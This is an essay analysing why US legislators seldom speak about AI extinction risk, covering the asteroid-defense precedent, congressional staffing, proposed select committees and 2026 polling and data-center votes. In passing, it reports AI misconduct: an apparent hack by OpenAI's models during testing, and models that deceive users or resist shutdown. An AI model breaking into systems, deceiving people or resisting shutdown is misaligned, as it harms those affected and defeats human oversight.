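Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the claim a day later, but a House subcommittee still held hearings that May, just before the release of the disaster films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. Members of both parties criticized NASA for doing too little. The films helped draw attention to the subject, though they might have made it look sillier. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, reports that NASA set up its search program that year to find 90 percent of the large asteroids within a decade,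 and reached that goal at the end of 2010.

People kept laughing at the threat from asteroids after the comet. In 2003 an official at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development still called the laughter "the biggest barrier we have", according to Lyman (2003), *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*. Two years later Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but provided no money for the work. NASA spent only $3.7 million on the search in 2009. In 2019 it spent $157 million on planetary defense, which by then included a test mission to knock an asteroid off course.

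Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) points out that the case for the search had not changed in those ten years. Dreier attributes the growth to a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding a suitable one, and to the interests of a Maryland laboratory that needed a new mission. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) also attributes the first large increase to the astronaut plan. By 2025 asteroid defense was ordinary committee business. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing that May, *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), states plainly that NASA had missed the 2020 deadline and found about 44 percent of the 140-meter objects.

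The comet made asteroids a respectable subject almost at once, but a dedicated search program took another four years and large budgets took more than fifteen. An end to ridicule would probably lead to more hearings on AI catastrophe, but it would not by itself lead legislators to pass a law.

### Where the comparison fails

Astronomers used crater counts and telescope surveys to estimate that an object more than a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, and a skeptical legislator could ask to see the calculation. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is an informed judgment, and other informed people give very different estimates.

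The asteroid problem also had a cheap first step, a survey that would remove most of the worry if it found no large asteroid headed for Earth. In testimony published by the Southwest Research Institute, Chapman stressed that people could find out whether a mile-wide asteroid was on its way. Tests of AI models can reveal dangerous behavior, but no existing test can show that a future superintelligence would be safe.

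Brown had to overcome laughter and a reluctant space agency, but no industry profited from asteroids or spent millions against him, and no rival country stood to gain if America acted. An official who stops worrying about ridicule over AI still faces opposition from industry and the prospect that a rival country will gain if America acts.

Delay was also much less dangerous. At the rate the astronomers calculated, the chance of a large impact in the 20 years between Brown's first request and the end of the survey was about 1 in 5,000, so Congress could laugh off the risk for a while with little danger. People who expect superintelligence within a few years believe that it can't safely do the same with AI. The comet also let people see a full-scale impact on a planet where nobody lives, and AI is unlikely to provide a comparable demonstration.

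### What makes it easier to speak

Officials risk less credibility when respected people give the same warning, provided that listeners trust those people's motives. The aerospace engineers helped Brown because they were a sober professional body. The weapons scientists at Los Alamos also had impressive credentials, but they seemed to be looking for funding. Coxon's critics attacked both his standing and his motives. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* dismissed him as a recent hire of no great seniority who had joined Anthropic intending to quit. He had worked there for four months, and he gave up his equity when he left. Senior colleagues at Anthropic backed his warning, but a suspicious listener could say that they were advertising the power of their own product. Retired generals and independent scientists are harder to dismiss on either ground.

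Colleagues who have already spoken help in a different way, by showing that a politician can say such things and survive politically. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians on extinction risk and asks them to take a public position, keeps a list of British legislators who have signed its statement for this reason. Beyer seemed to be thinking of his own colleagues when he wrote in September 2026 that he hoped the insiders' warnings would help them see the need for broad action. A colleague can also offer a first step that sounds normal. In 2024 Ted Lieu told Roll Call that he was still concerned about existential risk, and pointed to a provision he had sought with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Members could vote for that without mentioning superintelligence.

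Visible incidents probably ease this fear fastest, since an official can describe something that has happened instead of making predictions. The hack that OpenAI's models carried out during testing gave members of Congress a real case they could cite without sounding like science fiction. But a member who wants to use the hack as a warning about extinction still has to explain how a break-in at one company could lead to everyone's death, and colleagues are most likely to laugh at that explanation.

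## Thin staff expertise

A member who tells colleagues that a break-in at one company could foreshadow human extinction will face follow-up questions, and few offices employ anyone who can answer them. Some members may stay quiet because they can't defend the claim, and might speak if they had better help.

### How an office forms a view

By law, a House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as part-timers and interns. Many of them work in the district, helping constituents with problems such as late passports and veterans' benefits. Typically only three or four aides in Washington handle legislation. An aide who splits a 50-hour week evenly among eight subjects, one of them AI, has about six hours for AI, including meetings and mail. Senators have larger staffs but also sit on more committees.

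When an AI bill comes up, the aide usually reads a summary, calls the staff of the committee that handled it, and writes the member a short memo. The aide can also ask the Congressional Research Service, a branch of the Library of Congress with roughly 600 employees, which answers members' questions in confidence and explains the options without recommending any. Congress has held a hearing on the service's own use of AI, titled *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026).

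Members of Congress have interest groups and lobbyists "banging down their door to give them briefings", Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist who studies expertise in Congress, told the Associated Press in 2024. Members also turn to colleagues they trust, such as Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who then led the House's AI Caucus, called the caucus a safe place where "there isn't a bad or silly question".

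This system can handle a technical subject. Obernolte pointed out that members already vote on the rules of Medicare and Medicaid, which he considers harder to understand than computers. But aides working on health care can call hospitals, insurers, doctors and patients' groups, and check their claims against decades of data. Far fewer people can explain how humans might lose control of AI. These experts disagree with one another, and many work for the companies Congress would be regulating.

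### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It had a permanent staff of about 140 and hired outside experts for individual studies. Over two decades it published some 750 reports, which set out policy options without recommending one.

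Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and the new majority started with Congress itself. It cut House committee staff by about a third and ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. Critics said the office's reports arrived too late to affect votes and repeated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its skeptical 1980s studies of missile defense.

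Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators included $6 million to do so, but the Senate did not agree. That year Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, led a bill to revive the office in a faster form. Bill Foster was among the bill's supporters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, instead set up its own science and technology team.

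In June 2023 Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill to create a temporary commission of 20 people from computing, industry, labor, government and civil society to advise on AI rules, according to his office. Congress did not pass it. The day Lieu proposed the bill, Chuck Schumer admitted that on AI, "in many ways, we're starting from scratch", as quoted in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'* (Jalonick, 2023).

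A permanent technical office could have given worried members something to cite. An official who says "our own technical staff consider this possible" risks less ridicule than one who relies on a campaigner or a company. But members who disliked the findings of the Office of Technology Assessment's missile defense studies did not change their minds, and they held the studies against the office when it later needed support.

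### What advocates found on Capitol Hill

The most vivid accounts of ignorance in congressional offices come from a campaigner who writes as Mass_Driver. García Martínez quotes them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an essay about ControlAI's briefings in Britain, where members of Parliament often have only two to five staff.

In February 2025 Mass_Driver met a representative who did not know that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "aren't naturally human-interpretable". Engineers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, rather than writing out their behavior line by line. Nobody can simply read those numbers to learn why a model gave a particular answer. A person who thinks of AI as ordinary software will assume its makers can find and delete any bad behavior, and will have trouble seeing how they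 could lose control of it.

Two of the campaigner's other examples are weaker evidence. In December 2024 at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Plenty of AI researchers would not have known about this gap in employment law either. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for materials to help explain what a data center is. District staff mostly help constituents, and the director may have wanted the materials for them.

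Mass_Driver also had a stake in the matter, and told these stories to argue that donors should pay for more advocates and fewer researchers. García Martínez, who quotes the stories with approval, runs briefings for a living. Neither says how many offices already understood the subject, and a meeting with a well-informed aide makes a less interesting story. The stories show that some offices lacked basic facts in early 2025, but not how many, and most offices have probably learned a good deal since then from the events of 2026.

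Lawmakers make similar complaints, for different purposes. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described Congress as an old dog that doesn't like new tricks and called its poor grasp of AI a major challenge. If members "can't comprehend it, they can't comprehend the threats", he said, according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. He meant the threat of China's army getting American chips. Mast wants better-informed colleagues because he expects them to support export controls, much as ControlAI expects them to support a ban on superintelligence.

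### Experts on loan

Congressional offices that can't afford a specialist can host a fellow, usually a scientist or engineer whom an outside organization pays to work there for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

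Brendan Bordelon made Horizon controversial with an October 2023 article in POLITICO, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation takes extinction risk seriously and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics in his article feared that Horizon's fellows would draw Congress away from present harms such as bias. They also feared rules, such as licenses for advanced models, that would protect the leading companies from competitors.

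Horizon has said that it takes no policy positions and that its funders have no part in choosing or placing fellows. Even without direct control, a donor can shape a program by deciding which kind of expert to pay for. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AI fellows at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association also said that sponsors did not select or place the fellows. In 2023, a short-staffed office could therefore get free help with AI from fellows paid by a foundation worried about extinction or from fellows paid partly by the industry.

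Two years later, in January 2026, only about 11 members showed much worry about humanity's survival. If the fellows had been as influential as the critics feared, many more members would probably have warned of extinction by then. Fellows work for the member, who decides what to say in public. They may have had more effect on the details of bills, which a count of public statements would not show. The controversy may also have made their advice less useful as political cover, since an opponent can ask who paid for it.

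### Members who know the technology

If ignorance keeps members quiet, those with technical training should speak about catastrophe more often than others. *What Washington Says About AGI* seems to support this under the heading "Those who know the technology fear it", citing Foster, Lieu and Don Beyer, who trained in physics, computer science and machine learning. Foster says he has followed the exponential growth of AI's abilities for decades, and Beyer said he didn't want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

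But the analysis started with the most worried members and then looked at their backgrounds, so it would have found three technical people even if many others with the same training were unworried. A fairer test would start with the members who have technical training and check whether they are worried. Obernolte, who may have the best formal credentials of anyone in Congress, studied engineering at Caltech, earned his master's degree in AI at UCLA, and founded a video game company. He led the House's AI task force with Lieu and has talked about preventing harm from AI, but he is not on the January list of 21 members who take AGI seriously.

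With Obernolte included, three of the four members best known for studying computing or AI are among the 11 worried about humanity. The other eight come from the remaining 531 members, or 1.5 percent. The difference is large, but it is based on four people, and it would shrink under a wider definition of technical training that included members such as Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican with two engineering degrees from MIT who isn't on the list.

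Beyer was interested in AI before he took classes, and the classes did not at first make him sound alarmed. In 2024, while taking them, he called himself "an AI optimist" and told the Associated Press that no robots with red eyes would be coming soon, though he mentioned "deeper existential risks". His classes had taught him about bias, unreliable data and better cancer diagnoses. A machine learning degree teaches students how to build AI systems but little about whether a much more capable one would escape control.

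Members also don't need technical training to speak of AI as a catastrophic risk. Most of the other eight who do are lawyers or career politicians. Bernie Sanders has no technical background and relies on what Geoffrey Hinton told him. One conversation with a trusted scientist may help a willing politician more than having a specialist on staff.

Access to expert staff also doesn't predict who speaks of AI as a catastrophic risk. Brett Guthrie, Rick Crawford and Bruce Westerman chair the House committees on energy and commerce, intelligence, and natural resources, so each has far more professional staff than an ordinary member. All three take AGI seriously, but they talk about it as a race with China rather than as a possible catastrophe.

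The aims of the people who brief politicians also matter. In the summer of 2023, Schumer's bipartisan group held three closed briefings on AI for senators. Mike Rounds, a member of the group, said the aim was to make senators comfortable with AI, so that "it's not a boogeyman", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. He described AI as a machine that people program and need not fear. García Martínez tells British politicians nearly the opposite, that no engineer programmed the models that deceive their users or resist being shut down. Both kinds of briefing teach politicians about AI, but only hers is likely to lead them to give speeches about losing control of it.

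### Experiments on informing politicians

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of interest, which comparing members can't do. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In the other, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

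Adam Zelizer tested the same idea on American lawmakers in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Staff in a state legislature briefed randomly chosen lawmakers on particular bills, and the briefed lawmakers were more likely to cosponsor those bills. In later work he found signs that positions spread from briefed lawmakers to the colleagues they worked closely with. A few well-informed members could therefore influence many others, as Obernolte may influence the colleagues who come to him with questions.

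Information about voters also affects how legislators vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with local opinion than the other half did. So offices may also lack knowledge of their own voters.

These results make it hard to argue that politicians ignore what they learn. But a tax reminder is cheap, uncontroversial and entirely within a mayor's power, and the evidence for it was strong. Cosponsoring a state bill usually attracts far less notice than a speech about human extinction would. No study can offer comparable proof that the danger is real or that a given law would prevent it. None of the experiments tested whether a briefing can get a politician to say something that colleagues find absurd.

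The experiments are a better guide to narrow AI bills. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Obernolte and Lieu backed a version in the House. An office that learns of such a gap in the law can support a fix without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. More expertise would probably lead to more such bills before it led to more warnings.

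### The proposed select committee

The main proposal in 2026 for adding expertise is a select committee on AI, which Congress would create for this one subject, with its own members and staff. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders in September to set one up at the start of the next Congress. He wanted it to have bipartisan members and leaders, subpoena power over witnesses and documents, and the job of producing recommendations that Congress could act on. Its subjects would include national security, jobs, children, elections, energy and American leadership in AI.

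Senator Gallego's proposal also shows how a call for expertise can take the place of a warning. His office's press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, says his letter followed warnings from Jacob Coxon and a scientist at Anthropic that AI could destroy humanity. In the passages it quotes from the letter, Gallego wrote that Congress need not settle experts' disputes over "timelines or probabilities" before responding, which let him act on the warnings without saying whether he believed them.

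Other Democrats want a committee too. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called later in September for a bipartisan Senate panel (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu pitched one privately to House Democratic leaders. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, prefers a joint committee of both chambers and cites the danger of AI that does its own research.

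John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea of the committee after the midterms, in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself, to keep systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". He argued that the committee would help Democrats become the party Americans trust on AI. That argument may not persuade Republicans to join, though Gallego and Luján both want them on the committee.

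Existing committees have the most to lose from a new AI panel. Each has the right to hold hearings and write bills on certain subjects, and AI involves commerce, defense, law enforcement, labor and more. Solender reported in September that some House members privately objected to a new panel for this reason, though most of his sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. Hickenlooper tried to address the objection by saying the panel would complement other committees.

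When Nancy Pelosi proposed a House select committee on climate change in 2007, her fellow Democrat John Dingell, the chairman of the energy committee, said such panels were as useful as feathers on a fish. Pelosi got her committee, but it could not write legislation, and Dingell's committee kept control of the bills. An AI panel created on the same terms could question company executives and publish findings, but other committees would decide what to do with them.

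As of early December 2026, the committee was only a proposal. Democrats will take control of both chambers when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). In September, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had not decided about a House panel. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to get AI rules in place quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026), and Gallego was still promoting his version (Focal News, *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests*, 2026). A House majority can create a committee on its own, but opponents in the Senate could filibuster the resolution. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have at most 56 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

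A select committee would give Congress a group of members who could defend a claim about AI under questioning, and staff with time to check what companies say. There is some precedent for this, since the unusually serious June 2025 hearing on AGI took place in a House select committee. But that committee's subject was competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the danger from AI came up mostly as part of that contest. A panel on AI would also follow the purpose its founders set, and Gallego's list ranges from jobs to energy.

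The panel might also leave other offices knowing less. The ranking member who dismissed Coxon's warning supported the panel because its members could learn about AI so that the lawmaker's own staff wouldn't have to. For that lawmaker, thin expertise is partly a choice about how staff spend their time, and aides usually work on whatever their boss expects voters to ask about.

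## Public support without priority

Most American voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity still rank other issues higher. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters nationwide between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues. The poll found that 25 percent of respondents expected extinction and left AI off their list.

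The headline is less precise than the numbers. Saying that something "could" happen is a weaker claim than saying it is "likely", and people who may name only two issues can leave out one that worries them a great deal.

Voters who expected AI to cause human extinction seem to have been barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. If 27 percent thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI high, only about 2 percent did both. So about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI high, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Both fractions are rough because of rounding.

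One reason may be that people can agree with an alarming statement in a poll without having to do anything about it, and some who agree have hardly thought about it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, offered another explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They pointed out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

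A voter who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously may also see no way to vote on it. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. If both candidates seem equally bad on AI, it makes sense to choose between them on another issue, such as grocery prices.

### One district with 100,000 voters

A hypothetical example shows why officials pay more attention to an issue's salience, or how much it weighs with voters, than to how many people support it. Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a district, 70 percent of them favor a strict AI safety law, and 2 percent of those supporters would choose a candidate because of it. An official who backs the law gains at most 1,400 votes. Suppose also that 10 percent of voters oppose the law, perhaps because they think they would lose their jobs, and that a fifth of these opponents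 would vote on it. The official loses 2,000 votes from this group and ends up 600 votes worse off, even though supporters of the law outnumber opponents seven to one.

Persuading more people to support the law would not help much. If 80 percent supported it and 2 percent of those supporters based their vote on it, the official would gain 1,600 votes, which is still too few. But if the share of supporters who base their vote on it rose from 2 to 3 percent, the original 70,000 supporters would supply 2,100 votes, enough to make backing the law worthwhile.

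A primary makes the problem worse. Suppose 20,000 people vote in the official's party primary, and half of each committed group belongs to that party and votes. The official gains 700 votes and loses 1,000. The net loss of 300 is 1.5 percent of the primary vote, compared with 0.6 percent in the general election.

This simplifies how people vote. Some of the 1,400 would have supported the official anyway, and a voter who switches from the rival changes the margin by two. Many voters also stay loyal to their party when they disagree with it on an issue. In the November 2026 midterms, 62 percent of Republican voters told CBS News they opposed having a data center in their community. Yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), even though Democrats were the party more opposed to data centers.

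Officials also have to consider opinions that could become important later. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. A cautious official might prepare for a similar jump in concern about AI, but can do so by drafting a bill and waiting, which is much safer than giving a speech about extinction while few voters are paying attention.

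### Why the polls range from 1 to 56 percent

Polls from 2026 seem to disagree wildly about how much voters cared about AI. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports answers to an open-ended question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC News poll that asked for the most important issue facing the country. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), Alex Lundry, who built an online tracker of local votes on data centers, compares several election surveys and shows how much the results depend on the question. OpenAI paid for one of those surveys, which was conducted by the polling firm TrueDot. The lowest figure comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying at a November 10 webinar that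 AI was "literally the bottom option".

| Date in 2026 | Poll | What it measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 29–June 3 | The Argument | Two top issues | 6% AI | Jain |
| July 6–12 | Pew | The one issue voters most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | AI under 4% | Pew Research Center |
| October | NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
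| October 29 | TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers | Lundry |
| Election Day | AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centers were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% | Lundry |
| Election Day | NBC News exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
| After the election | Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI | Mills |

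Most of the gap comes from how many issues a person may choose. When people can name only one, AI competes with the cost of living, which 48 percent of registered voters called the top issue in a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). The exit poll asked about each issue separately, so voters could call AI a major factor and say the same about everything else, as many did. On that question, AI's 56 percent was low compared with 90 percent for government corruption, 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran and 73 percent for immigration enforcement.

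Importance ratings are high for the same reason. Eighty-four percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and majorities said the same about democracy, healthcare, education, immigration and foreign policy (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's late October ratings (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

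The wording also matters because people tend to attribute some influence to anything a pollster mentions. TrueDot tested this by randomly splitting a sample of 1,952 registered voters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent reported any influence. The exit poll's 56 percent probably includes many people who would have said no if they had first been asked a yes-or-no question.

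The polls also covered different subjects. The Argument and Cygnal asked about AI, NBC (in October) and the AP asked about AI data centers, and the exit poll combined the two. Someone whose electricity bill had doubled could be counted in the exit poll's 56 percent without having an opinion about AI models.

The TrueDot figure is somewhat suspect because OpenAI would presumably prefer data centers to look unimportant, but NBC News found the same 3 percent with a similar question. Reason argued that even this figure understates concern about data centers. It said that almost nobody would have named them in 2024, and that many of the people who named the cost of living in 2026 were thinking partly of power bills, which they blamed on data centers. That is a fair point about data centers, but it does little to show that voters were worried about superintelligence.

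A single poll can measure both public support for a policy and the priority people give the issue. On November 20–23, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 US citizens for their most important issue, then asked separately whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. A respondent could name inflation as the most important issue and still want tougher AI rules. Advocates can quote the support for regulation, but a politician deciding what to put in an ad will look at which issues respondents named as most important.

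None of these polls included a question about whether the danger of extinction affected anyone's vote. The closest available figure is from The Argument's poll, in which 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI high, though some of them may have ranked it high because of their jobs.

### What congressional aides expected

Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, surveyed senior congressional staff and published the results in May 2026. The staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living came first (93 percent), followed by the economy (74 percent) and health care (37 percent). Only 6 percent chose AI or data centers (7 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans). Fourteen percent chose energy, and some of them may have had data centers in mind.

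The 6 percent is a share of aides, not the aides' estimate of how many voters cared about AI. Nearly all of the aides expected at least three other issues to matter more. Judging by the exit poll, they were right, since AI and data centers trailed corruption, the cost of living, Iran and immigration.

The aides were less accurate about some other issues. Only 5 percent chose voting rights and protecting democracy, but in the survey by Kiley and colleagues, 73 percent of voters called the future of democracy very important to their vote, a larger share than for healthcare. Voters in that survey could call any number of issues important, so the gap looks larger than it is.

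Most aides also failed to foresee how prominent data centers would become. By the fall, candidates across the country were running ads about them. Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed building a data center in their own community (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). Aides who saw such numbers had good reason to discount them, since most issues with lopsided polls never decide an election.

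### How well politicians know what voters want

Politicians often misjudge public opinion, so some may be silent about catastrophe because they underestimate how many voters share the worry. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, draws on surveys of 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014. It compares their guesses about constituents' views on nine issues with estimates of the constituents' actual views. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were, and Republicans were further off. Broockman and Skovron suspected that this was partly because Republican citizens had been contacting legislators more often, so offices heard from an unrepresentative group.

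Later studies have mostly supported the finding. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?* (2023), and most made the same mistake. That makes it harder to blame the error entirely on who calls American offices. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, found that senior congressional aides also misjudged their constituents, especially aides who relied on conservative and business groups for information.

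Politicians who are offered polling data don't always use it or learn from it. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use a website that showed what their constituents thought. Only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterward. Local poll results did sway legislators in the 2008 New Mexico experiment, but those legislators got one result about one spending proposal, which is easier to use than a website covering many issues.

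These studies did not ask about AI, and they measured whether politicians knew which side voters were on, not how much voters cared. Correcting an official's mistake about support might change little. In the made-up district, an official who thinks 50 percent of voters favor the safety law, when 70 percent do, expects to gain 1,000 votes from it instead of 1,400. Both numbers are smaller than the 2,000 votes on the other side.

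Phone calls to an official's office are a poor sample of what voters think, but they may be a reasonable measure of salience, because people who take the trouble to call about an issue are more likely than others to vote on it. If hardly anyone calls about extinction, the official may be right to conclude that few votes depend on it, even if some voters are worried.

Misjudging public support matters more for an official's fear of ridicule than for votes. An official who thinks only cranks expect extinction will overestimate how foolish a warning would sound. The Argument's 27 percent is useful evidence against that belief. That is more than enough people for an official to mention the subject without seeming to have invented it, even if few of them would change their vote over it.

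### The local votes against data centers

Americans had their most direct chance to vote on the AI industry in local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, 2026, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build, Mills reported. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

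Lundry counted 47 measures. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and received 73 percent of the about 260,000 votes cast. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn the city council's decision to rezone land for a developer's project, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

The places that voted were not typical of the country, since in some of them residents had gathered signatures because they were angry about a project. But opposition was also widespread elsewhere. In the exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of registered voters disliked officials who supported building one nearby, while 8 percent liked them for it.

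Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, said at the webinar Mills covered that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott still lost, to a Democrat who had promised to halt approvals of new data centers. Democrats who took a hard line on them also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

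It is harder to say whether opposing data centers won anyone an election. Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and candidates such as Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, tied data centers to the cost of living. *Reason* reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, but suggested this was because so many of their opponents had turned against data centers too.

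Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the midterms had favored rapid AI development in their votes and statements. This is weak evidence that voters punished them for it, because Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats were, and Republicans did very badly that year overall. The finding would mean more if Newsweek had also looked at the Republicans who kept their seats. Super PACs funded by the AI industry also spent heavily in the election, which makes it even harder to tell what voters were reacting to.

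The politicians' behavior is clearer evidence than the results. Reason called data centers practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. Once voters seemed ready to punish officials for taking the wrong position, officials in both parties changed their positions within months. Years of polls showing worry about AI in general never prompted a similarly quick change in Congress.

### Can anger about power bills become concern about extinction?

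Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters. Data centers became an issue without a crisis, because people could see them being built and thought they were paying for them. In the TrueDot survey, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills (23 percent), followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15 percent each) and water use (13 percent). A University of Houston poll found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

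People also objected to having no say. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. A local ballot measure gave them a way to respond. Lundry pointed out that people can vote down a building next to their subdivision, which they can't do with grocery prices.

Opposition to data centers was strongest when the question was most concrete. By Lundry's count, when voters decided directly whether they wanted data centers, an average of 81 percent voted against them. Procedural measures that never mentioned data centers, such as requiring a citywide vote on big developments, averaged only 51 percent support. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town.

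This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the same voters will take up the risk of extinction. Superintelligence has no site that a town could zone out, and nobody gets a monthly bill for it. Measures that might reduce the danger, such as testing models before release or an agreement with China, look more like the process rules that barely passed than like a ban on a building.

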